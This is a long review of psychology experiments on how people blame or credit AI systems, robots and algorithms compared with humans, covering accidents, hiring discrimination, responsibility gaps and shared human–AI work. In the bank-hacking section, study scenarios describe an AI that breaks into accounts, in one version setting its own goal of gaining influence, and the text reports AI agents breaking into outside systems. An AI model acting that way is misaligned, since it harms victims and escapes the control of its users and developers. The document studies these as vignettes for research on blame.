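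In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. In one version, the AI was described as Tony, a fun-loving guitar player with situational awareness who can make intentional decisions. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility, and they assigned more to the AI and less to the company when the AI was Tony. But Joo used one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company). Ordinary two-tailed tests would double both p-values, and neither result would be significant.

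The three studies therefore offer fairly consistent evidence that a humanlike mind raises blame for the AI, but only weak evidence that it reduces blame for the humans. The company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total, so any increase for the AI had to come from someone else. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly in any of the studies. Participants in all three blamed the AI less than they blamed the humans.

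It is also unclear what participants believed about Tay. The details raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0, which is still below the midpoint of the scale. A fondness for *Star Wars* has no bearing on whether a system knew it was treating hospital staff unfairly. The description may have changed a few people's beliefs, or encouraged people to talk about the AI as if it were a person.

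### A robot or a machine

Even a label can make a difference. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) described 24 accidents in which either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" injured someone, keeping the rest of the text the same. In one, the robot or machine is moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impales the shoulder of a car worker repairing a conveyor belt. Each participant read about eight different accidents, four involving robots and four involving machines.

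In the first study, with 145 people, the robots were rated 0.27 points higher on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame, on seven-point scales. In the second study, with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35. Blame for the safety manager, measured in the first study, was almost the same for both labels.

These effects are small, and readers may have inferred different facts from the labels. An autonomous robot controls its own movements, while a "fabrication machine" may have a human operator. Readers who assumed this difference were applying the same standard to two different accidents. The blame score also averaged three questions, one of which asked whether the robot or machine had caused the accident, so some of the extra "blame" may have been a judgment about causes.

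In a third study, Dawtry and Callan varied the robot's abilities and left out the causal question. A humanoid military robot fired its machine gun during a raid, and a girl later died. The 282 participants gave the robot an average of 3.53 points of blame when it had better sensors, planned its own movements and needed less human oversight, and 2.95 when it was less capable. They gave the commanding officer about 5 points and the operator slightly less in both cases. As in Joo's second study, making the machine seem more capable increased its blame without reducing the humans' blame.

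People could blame a machine without thinking it could feel. In Dawtry and Callan's second study, participants rated the robots' capacity for experience close to zero. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* found that people considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. In Joo's first study, however, perceived experience predicted the AI's share of responsibility better than perceived agency did. One of the two questions used to measure experience asked whether the AI had a personality, and someone could say yes to that without thinking the AI feels anything.

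### What makes a machine seem like a moral agent

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents. It found that humanlike behaviour can promote this impression. The machine's appearance and presentation may also affect it, as may the age of the person judging, the cultural setting, and the context, such as military or other high-stakes situations.

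Some of these influences also appear in individual experiments. Among people who read about the robot Jarvis, older people blamed it slightly less. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier work in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one when a task failed. They also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result. With language models, the cues are mostly verbal. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, expressing emotions, personal opinions or confidence can make a model seem more humanlike.

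A machine's appearance is one of the less dependable influences on how people judge it, since Malle and Scheutz could not consistently reproduce its effect in the mine dilemma. Experiments that varied abilities such as foreseeing harm and acting without supervision give more direct evidence that these abilities affect judgments.

In their review, Tok and colleagues conclude that people see machines as having "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. But researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency, so the review also includes indirect signs of it, such as blame. The review therefore can't show whether people who blame a machine are making a moral judgment.

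### Blaming a wire

People also use the word "blame" for things that obviously have no mind. In a story by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but one day both do. People tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although both wires were necessary.

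Researchers had assumed that nobody would hold a wire responsible for a short circuit, and had used the case to show that norms affect judgments about causes even where blame does not apply. In *Crossed Wires*, Sytsma (2021) tested that assumption in six studies with 1,492 people. Participants tended to say that the object that violated the norm was the cause, was responsible and was to blame. Sytsma concludes that they used these words in a broadly normative but not distinctively moral sense, to mean roughly that the wire had caused the short circuit by being where it should not have been.

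On this deflationary reading, people who blame a robot may mean only that it caused harm by not working as it should. They need not believe it had intentions or deserved resentment or punishment. This would explain why people blame machines they think can't feel, and why they called the simplest Jarvis's action as wrong as the others'.

The effect of knowledge is harder to explain on the deflationary reading. In the first Jarvis experiment, participants blamed the robot more when it knew about the pollution, and the effect of knowledge did not differ significantly between the robot and the other agents (p = 0.058). A wire can't know anything, so knowledge can't affect how much people blame it. A defender of the deflationary reading could reply that a robot that pollutes despite having been informed about the pollution is working worse than one that lacks this information. Knowledge would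 then raise blame because it shows that the fault is in the robot's decision and not in the information it received.

### Belief or a manner of speaking

People may also say that a machine "knows" or "wants" something because this is a convenient way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. A driver who sees a self-driving car signalling may say that it wants to change lanes, without believing that the car has desires.

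Stuart and Kneer tested whether their participants were speaking loosely when they said that a robot knew something. After the main questions, they showed four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Someone who had been speaking loosely could now reject "knew" for the robot and accept "had information". But participants' preferences among the statements were no different for the robot than for the human or the firm, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really mean it when they say that a robot knows something.

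But participants may not have noticed the distinctions. Among those who read about the robot, the four ratings correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.97, as they would if people thought the four statements meant the same thing. The quotation marks should also have seemed odd for a human employee who plainly did know, yet they made no more difference for the employee than for the robot. A better test would explain the difference between knowing and merely storing information, then make people choose between the two.

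When people explain their judgments in their own words, they often refer to a machine's mind. Stuart and Kneer cite a 2016 study in which participants justified blaming both robots and humans by the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI chose harmful means to a user's harmless goal, and 26% of participants' explanations concerned intent or foreseeability, while 18% mentioned norm violations. Such explanations count against the idea that people blame machines only for malfunctioning. They don't rule out the intentional stance, because someone who takes it would use the same words.

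Stuart and Kneer also describe an experiment by Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager, in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. The robot failed in both cases, so if blaming it meant only that it had malfunctioned, people would have no obvious reason to treat the two failures differently.

Brain activity provides evidence that does not depend on the choice of words. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) told participants good, neutral or bad things about real humanoid robots, such as that one reports children to the secret police. Participants then saw more negative expressions on the neutral faces of the robots with bad reputations. The team also recorded the brain activity of 30 people. The stories affected an early response linked to perceiving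 faces and a later one linked to evaluating them, but not a fast emotional response that such stories typically change when the faces are human.

The early response suggests that people actually see intentions in a robot's face, rather than just talking as if they do. But they can see an intention without believing the robot has one, just as they can see a face in a cloud without believing it is there. And if people react less emotionally to a bad robot than to a bad person, they may blame it without the resentment that usually comes with blaming someone.

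Many people deny that machines have minds when researchers ask them directly. In a study by Jaime Banks that Stuart and Kneer cite, about 60% said that a particular robot had none. Unless knowing something requires a mind, these people could consistently say that a robot literally knows something. Some people may think that a robot knows about a risk if it has the information and can use it to decide what to do. They would mean "knows" literally, but mean less by it than a philosopher might. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, report that researchers differ widely in how they describe and study such attributions.

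A robot that knowingly does harm usually also seems faulty. A more decisive experiment would need only two versions of the Jarvis story to separate what the robot knows from how well it works.

| Version of the robot | Blame if people judge what it knowingly did | Blame if people judge whether it worked properly |
|---|---|---|
| Works exactly as designed and knowingly pollutes the groundwater | High | Low |
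| Breaks down and pollutes the groundwater without any information about it | Low | High |

Researchers could also let participants say that the robot "malfunctioned" before asking about blame. If people had been using "blame" only because they had no better word, their blame ratings should then fall.

The answers would probably vary from person to person. An average blame rating near the middle of the scale, like a similar rating of intention, could combine people who think the robot knew what it was doing, people who think it broke, and people who, like many in the drone studies, think the question makes no sense.

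## Discrimination and good deeds: where machines get less blame and less credit

A manager who keeps rejecting qualified women may dislike women or think they belong in other jobs. Few people would suspect either of a program that scores applications, even if it rejects just as many qualified women. If people judge discrimination by its motive, they should object less when a machine does it. That would reverse the pattern in accidents such as the falling-tree crash, where people judged the machine more harshly than the human.

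### Bias in hiring, admissions, pay and policing

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote 24 stories about fairness, each with a human and a machine version. In one, a company replaces its human resources manager with a new manager or an algorithm that picks candidates for interviews. An audit reveals that the replacement never selects Hispanic candidates, even when they are as well qualified as the others. In the matching good version, the audit finds that the replacement is fairer to Hispanic candidates than the previous system was. Other stories concern African American or Asian people, or take place in university admissions, pay reviews and policing, where the story is about a new squad of officers or robots.

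When the newcomer was biased, participants always thought the human had acted more intentionally and was more responsible than the machine. In several stories they also judged the human's bias more harmful and more wrong, especially when it affected African American or Hispanic people in admissions or pay. These differences in moral judgment were small, however, and the researchers concluded that people judge unfair treatment by its outcome rather than by the intention. Elsewhere in the book they say that differences in perceived intention mostly explain why people judge humans more harshly for unfairness. Both claims can be true only if the difference that intention explains is small.

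Participants did not want an algorithm to take over from the biased human, either. They preferred to bring in another person.

When the newcomer corrected a bias, participants were more willing to promote the human than the machine. Hidalgo and colleagues interpret this as extra credit for the human, but participants might instead have doubted that a program for sorting applications could do a more senior job. Most other ratings of the good deeds differed little between humans and machines, except in policing, where participants judged the fairer human officers much more favourably than the fairer robots. Unease about robot police could explain part of that gap.

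### Outrage and the missing motive

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested whether an algorithm's lack of motive makes people less angry when it discriminates. They based their stories on a recruitment algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped. It had marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In the main story, a technology company hires almost none of the many women who apply. An audit traces this to the first stage of selection, where either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm, depending on the version, systematically rated women lower than men.

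The main test of outrage used the answers of 770 Americans on 100-point scales. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 74.7 and the algorithm's at 59.4. Their outrage, an average of how angry, outraged and disgusted they were, was 73.4 for the specialist's discrimination and 61.1 for the algorithm's.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether perceived prejudice could account for the difference in outrage. Each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage. Participants saw about 15.3 points less prejudice in the algorithm, so the expected drop in outrage is 15.3 × 0.85, or about 13 points. The actual drop was 12.3, so perceived prejudice accounted for all of it. But the analysis can't show which came first, because participants who were already angry may have rated the culprit as more prejudiced.

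To test the direction of cause, a later experiment with 783 people varied who had written the software. Some participants read that it came from a company known for being hostile to women and paying them less, and others that it came from a company founded and run by women, with equal pay. On a seven-point scale, outrage at the algorithm was 5.83 in the first case, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human who discriminated, and 4.96 in the second. This supports the explanation, although some participants may have been reacting to how the software company treated its own staff.

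The basic difference in outrage is fairly well supported, but its size varies. In two of the experiments, the researchers recruited more participants after the first batch showed no significant difference, a practice that makes a false positive more likely. However, they found the same difference in five further studies, which also covered discrimination by race and age. In the largest, with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

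Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the gap. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at a human and their outrage at an algorithm.

The explanation is less certain, because Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report the opposite perception in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies, 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. Participants in the two projects may have made different assumptions about who built the algorithms, but nobody has tested whether that explains the conflicting results.

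### What people think of the company

A company might hope to protect its reputation by blaming an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues measured opinions of the company in several ways. The table compares these opinions with outrage at the discrimination itself. All ratings are out of 100.

| What participants rated | Human selects | Algorithm selects |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73.4 | 61.1 |
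| Outrage at the company's hiring practices, before they learned of any discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| Outrage at the company's hiring practices, after they learned of it | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Negative judgment of the company for discrimination | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |

Participants objected to the use of an algorithm before they knew that anything had gone wrong. Learning of the discrimination then raised their outrage at the company by 41 points if it used an algorithm and by 49 if it used a human. The smaller increase fits the missing-motive explanation, but participants ended up no less outraged at the company that used the algorithm. Their final outrage at that company was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.144).

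In another experiment, each participant compared two companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm about five points less harshly. The questions covered blame and punishment as well as anger. Seeing both companies at once may have made people think harder about motives.

The largest gap was in legal liability, but the researchers had told participants, all of them men, that the women were suing for intentional discrimination and would have to show intentional prejudice. A participant who saw no prejudice in the algorithm had good reason to reject the claim, even if he thought the company had treated the women badly. So the result doesn't show that people would excuse the company under a law that didn't require intent.

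### Six kinds of wrong

Discrimination is one kind of unfairness, which is itself only one kind of wrong. Maninger and Shank compared people's judgments of humans and machines in 18 short scenes covering the six kinds of wrong in moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a small set of basic concerns. The table gives results from their second study, which used closely matched human and machine scenes.

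| Kind of wrong | Example with a machine | Whose behaviour participants judged more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans | The human's |
| Unfairness | A robot referee makes bad calls that help its favoured team | No significant difference |
| Betrayal | A robot mascot boos its own school's team | No significant difference |
| Subversion of authority | A robot turns its back while its user questions its work | The human's |
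| Degradation | A robot in a morgue leaves its spare battery on a dead body to charge | No significant difference |
| Oppression | An automated HR system bans bright colours at work | No significant difference |

Overall, participants said the behaviour was not morally wrong in 21.9% of judgments about machines and 17.7% of judgments about humans. Most of this difference came from scenes about authority, where the figures were 39.1% and 18.1%. This may be because an employee who turns their back on a boss seems insolent, while a robot that does the same to its user seems badly designed.

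Participants judged the behaviour almost as wrong when a machine did it as when a human did, but they blamed the machine far less. On five-point scales, average wrongness was 3.41 for machines and 3.56 for humans, while average blame was 2.34 for machines and 3.88 for humans.

Maninger and Shank estimated how much participants would blame a human and a machine for unfairness if they perceived the same wrongness, intention, reasons, responsibility and ability to change the outcome in both cases. With these held equal, participants blamed the machine more. Their leniency towards unfair machines therefore seems to come from what they think a machine can do or intend, not from a belief that machines should get away with unfairness. Only four scenes involved unfairness, so the result may not extend to other kinds of unfairness.

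People may judge machines more harshly for accidents because the harm is physical or because nobody meant it. In the harm scenes, which look deliberate, participants judged the human more harshly than the machine. This suggests that apparent intent matters more than whether the wrong counts as harm. But two of the three scenes involve insults rather than physical injury, so they are a weak test.

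### Stronger reactions on request

In *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same leniency in China. Their 176 participants read about three unfair decisions by either an HR manager or an AI. One screened out experienced applicants who had not attended prestigious universities, one chose mostly people over 35 for redundancy, and one promoted almost no women. Participants answered 15 questions about their moral judgments, emotions and willingness to act.

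The published version, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (2026), gives the average reactions on a seven-point scale.

| Discrimination by | AI decides | Human decides |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 4.14 | 5.05 |
| Age | 4.39 | 5.30 |
| Gender | 4.49 | 5.28 |

The gap was about the same for all three, but it depended on the type of reaction. Participants' moral judgments of the AI were 0.5 points weaker than those of the human, while their emotions and willingness to act were each more than a point weaker. People recognized the wrong fairly well whoever committed it, as in Maninger and Shank's scenes, but they were less inclined to get angry or act when a machine was responsible.

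Hu and colleagues then tried to strengthen these reactions by changing how people saw AI's mind. Reading an article that described an AI system as self-aware and capable of complex reasoning raised reactions to a sexist hiring AI from 4.79 to 5.30. In a separate experiment, an article about AI that recognizes and responds to emotions raised them from 4.11 to 4.89. Similar articles about thoughtful or sensitive humans did not change reactions to a human manager.

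In the final experiment, 213 people read one of four texts before judging the hiring AI. The first, a control, gave a short history of AI technology. The second was a humanlike introduction from a driving assistant called Luyao, the third praised AI as objective and fair, and the fourth combined the second and third.

| Text that participants read first | Average reaction to the sexist AI (1–7) |
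|---|---|
| History of AI technology | 3.55 |
| AI as objective and fair | 4.85 |
| Humanlike AI | 5.07 |
| Both | 5.64 |

A two-point increase is very large, but the starting point was unusually low. In the earlier experiment about reasoning, participants who had read a neutral text rated the same hiring story 4.79. Compared with that figure, praising AI's fairness made almost no difference, and the combined text added less than a point. The history of AI may have lowered reactions by reminding readers that AI is just technology. The two experiments also recruited people from different websites, so the comparison is rough.

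It is also odd that a friendly driving assistant makes people angrier at a different system that screens job applications. Bigman and colleagues compared responses to the hiring algorithm when it was itself described as humanlike, with its own tastes and preferences, and when it was described as a mathematical process. Among 737 people, the humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 but left outrage at about 52. They suggest that a humanlike machine seems more prejudiced but also attracts more trust and forgiveness, and that the two effects cancelled out. Making an AI seem human is therefore an unreliable way to make people care about its unfairness, and if it does work, it may be by giving them false beliefs about the AI.

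### Credit for good deeds

If people blame a machine less because they see no motive behind its actions, they should also praise it less. Bigman and colleagues tested this with two companies that hired a larger share of women than 95% of technology companies. One company used an algorithm to select applicants, and the other used an HR specialist. Among the 211 participants in the analysis, those who read about these companies gave the one with the specialist an average of 50.8 points of praise and the one with the algorithm 41.9.

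This is the most direct evidence that machines bring less credit, but it has two weaknesses. First, the specialist and the algorithm in the story achieved the good result by systematically rating women above men, which some participants may have seen as discrimination against men. Second, participants also criticized the company with the algorithm more (28.2 points versus 20.2). A missing motive could explain why they gave less praise, but not why they criticized more. They may have disliked the use of an algorithm regardless of the result. The outrage at the other company before any discrimination came to light suggests this.

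Li and colleagues found that when people praise one another, outcomes matter at least as much as intentions, whereas intentions usually matter more for blame. A machine that seems to lack intentions should therefore lose less praise than blame. Yet in Bigman's comparison, using an algorithm reduced praise for the good company by nine points and criticism of the bad one by only five. A general dislike of algorithms would produce this imbalance, because it would lower praise for the good company and add to criticism of the bad one.

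Evidence from other settings is mixed. In the tsunami stories, participants judged an algorithm that saved a whole town less favourably than a politician who did the same. But when a human drove with an AI assistant, participants gave the assistant a larger share of responsibility for a safe journey than for a crash. People may accept that a machine contributed to a success but still be reluctant to admire it.

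Credit also becomes uncertain when a person uses AI to produce something. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful. That person had worked without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on their own earlier work.

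Participants generally gave more credit for beneficial results to users of the personalized model than to users of the standard one. Because the user's earlier work had shaped the personalized model, participants may have felt that more of the result came from the user. Blame for harmful results did not differ significantly between the two models, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for harm produced with either model than for harm produced without AI. The study looked at credit for the user, so it can't show how much people would praise the model.

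### Unfair systems and the lack of protest

Anger at unfair treatment leads people to punish it and organize against it. An HR manager may turn away hundreds of applicants, while an algorithm can turn away many thousands. If people get angry only when they see a prejudiced motive, an algorithm could do far more harm than any manager and meet less resistance. Bigman and colleagues warn that discrimination by algorithms could go "unnoticed and unopposed".

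What people say they would do provides some evidence for this concern. Hu's participants were less willing to act against the AI than against the human, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were less willing to sign petitions against discriminatory algorithms. But the Norwegian technology workers were no less likely to want an apology, an internal audit or greater efforts to hire women when an algorithm was responsible. That study had only 155 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, outrage at the algorithm in Bigman's main test was substantial, at 61 points out of 100.

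The difficulty of detecting discrimination may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of outrage. In the hiring stories, participants learn from an audit or the narrator that the selection process was biased. Real applicants usually know only that a company has rejected them. A prejudiced manager may reveal his bias in a remark, but an algorithm's bias may show only in a comparison of many decisions.

One reply to the concern is that anger at bad motives was never a good defence against this kind of unfairness. Bigman and colleagues describe how an algorithm might mark women down because its data show that they leave their jobs sooner. They might be leaving because the workplace is sexist. The algorithm would then pass on the effects of that sexism even if nobody who built it disliked women. Comparing how the system treats men and women could reveal a problem that a search for prejudiced motives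 might miss.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that employment practices with discriminatory results can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Hidalgo and colleagues note that the creators of a biased algorithm could be liable on the same basis, and they see a growing role for independent auditors who check and certify algorithms. Judging machines by their outcomes suits systems that can discriminate without prejudice, even if it may look like a double standard in accidents.

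People who judge by outcomes still have to decide which outcome is fair. Hidalgo and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size applying for loans, in which 40% of one group and 20% of the other would repay. Suppose each group has 100 people. An auditor could call either of two lending policies unfair. If a bank lends to 20 people in each group, both groups have the same chance of a loan, but the bank turns away 20 people in the first group who would have repaid. If it lends to everyone who would repay, the first group receives twice as many loans as the second.

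Judging a model by signs of prejudice can also conflict with judging it by its results. Hidalgo and colleagues describe research by Jon Kleinberg and others on university admissions, in which a model that used applicants' race produced fairer and more efficient results than one that ignored it. A model that ignores race may miss that an equal test score can reflect greater ability in a student who had fewer advantages. Someone looking for signs of prejudice would probably distrust the model that used race, even though a comparison of the results would favor it.

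## Who else is blamed: users, developers, victims and other AIs

An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, seldom causes harm on its own. One company develops it, another may deploy it, and a user tells it what to do. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' computer systems. Anyone judging such a case has to divide the blame among several parties, so asking only whether people blame a machine more or less than a human is no longer enough.

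### Too little blame or too much

A common principle in ethics is that people are responsible only for what they can control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used this principle to argue that learning machines can create responsibility gaps. Their behaviour changes with experience, so the people who build and use them may be unable to predict or control it.

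Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it could be unfair to blame either the programmers or the commanding officer. He compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also argued that the machine could not be responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment. John Danaher added that people still want to punish someone for the harm, even when nobody deserves it. He called this mismatch a retribution gap and warned that people might scapegoat an innocent person or lose trust in the law.

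Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a similar danger, in which the nearest human operator absorbs too much of the responsibility for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's case on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot, who is either an experienced human or an AI that can make its own decisions, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot (by 0.89 standard deviations) but the general more responsible when he had sent the AI (by 0.65 standard deviations). The average responsibility of the general and the pilot together hardly differed between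 the two versions.

Participants held the AI partly responsible, although philosophers on all sides of the debate think this makes no sense. They also held the general more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human. He gave the same order in both versions, so the increase must come from sending an AI. Whether the increase is unfair depends on whether sending the AI was careless, which the story leaves open.

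Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. Their ratings support this only in that participants rated the general who sent the AI as less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. Because Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, their study is only indirect evidence that people want retribution.

### An AI that hacks a bank

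In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado describe five studies of a harm for which several parties could be blamed. In the scenario, an AI that millions of people use hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

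The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown tells it to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In another, he asks it to "generate money quickly" and it decides to hack the bank. In the last, he only mentions that he wants to raise money for a political campaign, and the AI hacks the bank because it concludes that money would increase its own influence.

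| Version | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Participants blamed the user, Brown, far more than the AI if he had ordered the crime, but blamed the AI more if it had chosen the crime itself. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made no significant difference. Surprisingly, Brown still received an average of 49 points of blame in that version, where he had asked for nothing. The ratings varied widely, so this average probably combines people who thought he had done nothing wrong with people who thought he had triggered the AI's actions.

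When one human orders another to do something harmful, people usually see the one who carries out the order as more of a cause of the harm, because that person is closer to it. When a human gave the order to an AI, participants saw the human as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado think this is because a human can refuse an order, whereas people see an AI that follows orders as a tool under its user's control.

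### Swapping the roles

In the third study, the AI gives the instruction and Brown breaks into the accounts. The AI tells him either to hack the bank or just to make money quickly, in which case he decides on his own to hack the bank. The table compares blame ratings from this study's 160 participants with those from the original stories, so each row shows a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Blame if a human does it | Blame if an AI does it |
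|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked for money and decides to hack | 94 | 74 |

People don't always see the human as the main cause. In Carro and Lagnado's original stories, participants rated the AI as more causal than the user whenever the AI had chosen to hack the bank. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, participants consistently judged the human as more causal, as the abstract reports. They rated the causal role of Brown, the human, at 84 and the AI's at 56 when he followed its order, and at 93 and 27 when the hack was his own idea.

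In all the results, people blame a human more than an AI in the same role, and see the human as more of a cause. The gaps in blame range from 20 to 40 points, much larger than most differences in research on crashes and dilemmas. However, Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for the original and reversed stories instead of randomly splitting one group between them, which weakens the comparison. The average ages of the two groups were 38 and 45.

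Being under orders also excused the AI much more than it excused the human. An order reduced the AI's blame from 74 to 47, but reduced Brown's only from 94 to 87. This may not be a double standard, because users are supposed to direct an AI, but an AI has no authority over its users. Brown could have ignored the AI's order. The pilot in the drone dilemma had a better excuse, because his orders came from his lawful commanders.

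### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the AI's developer and made the developer partly at fault. In the version where the user orders the hack, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI decides to hack, the developer had not tested it properly.

| Version | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
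|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI decides to hack | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI had decided to hack the bank, participants blamed the developer most, and significantly more than the AI (p = 0.004). Carro and Lagnado argue that this counts against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible for the acts of an autonomous system. However, the responsibility gap concerns harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. This developer was careless, so it would be responsible under almost any theory. A better study would describe a developer that had tested the AI thoroughly and still missed the danger.

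Mentioning the developer also seemed to reduce the user's blame. When the AI had decided to hack, people blamed the user 13 points less than in the second study, but the AI only 5 points less. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only people's judgments of the other humans. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the drop in the user's blame was only just significant (p = 0.044) and did not differ significantly from the drop in the AI's.

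The user's lower blame is also odd because, in this version, he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it closely. People heavily blame drivers of partially automated cars for failing to supervise the car. Perhaps they don't think an assistant needs supervision when asked to make some money, or perhaps the developer's failure seemed so much worse that the user's hardly mattered.

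### Splitting the AI into parts

Many AI agents combine a language model, which interprets the request and plans what to do, with software tools that carry out the plan. In the fifth study, also with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado described these parts separately and asked how much blame each deserved. When the user had ordered the hack, he received 93 points of blame, the language model 48 and the tool 50. When the AI had made the decision, the tool received 79, the language model 70 and the user 28.

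People blamed the tool more than the language model, even though the language model had directed it to hack the accounts. People also blame a human who carries out an instruction more than the human who gave it, so they may tend to blame the nearest cause even when both candidates are machines.

The change in the user's blame is more troubling. He did the same thing in the second study, where he received 50 points. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame the machines more without blaming him less. In Joo's experiments on humanlike AI, participants blamed the humans less only when they had to divide a fixed total of blame. Describing the machine's inner workings in more detail may make its user seem less important. If so, a lawyer or journalist could change how much people blame the user without changing the facts of what the user did.

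### Sharing a task with an AI

In many offices, a person and an AI work on the same decision, and it is hard to tell which of them made a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four experiments about bank loans. Two teammates, either two humans or a human and an AI, assess loan applications together. An investigation then finds that the team made a serious mistake, without identifying which teammate was at fault.

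Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the human employee and the teammate. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged somebody else.

| Experiment and mistake | Who the employee is | Employee's share with an AI teammate | Employee's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discrimination | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
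| 2: Falsified financial information | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: Loans too large to repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: Discrimination | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The employee received 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. In the second experiment, the gap was similar whether the mistake was serious or just a nuisance that made another team work overtime.

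Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as having less autonomy, or freedom to decide. In the second experiment, participants rated the human's autonomy, relative to the teammate's, 17.6 points higher when the teammate was an AI. Each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility, so autonomy could account for 17.6 × 0.30, or about 5.3, of the 12.2-point gap, which is less than half. The researchers found no sign that people took responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth or because they saw little mind in it. They did not preregister any of the experiments, so they were not bound to hypotheses and analyses set in advance.

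Any responsibility that participants took from the AI on the slider went automatically to the human, so they may have only been reluctant to hold an AI responsible. Kneer and Christen's study used a separate scale for each party. The general's rating rose when he sent an AI, so at least in that case people held the human more responsible in absolute terms.

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, seem to report the opposite. In three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, people judged someone who had done wrong with an AI's help more leniently when they imagined being the wrongdoer or when the wrongdoer belonged to their own group. They also held the AI more responsible for their own wrongs than for other people's. In the first study, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after they, or someone called Alex, had set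 it to "Assertive" mode. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average judgment was −32.6 for themselves and −36.0 for Alex.

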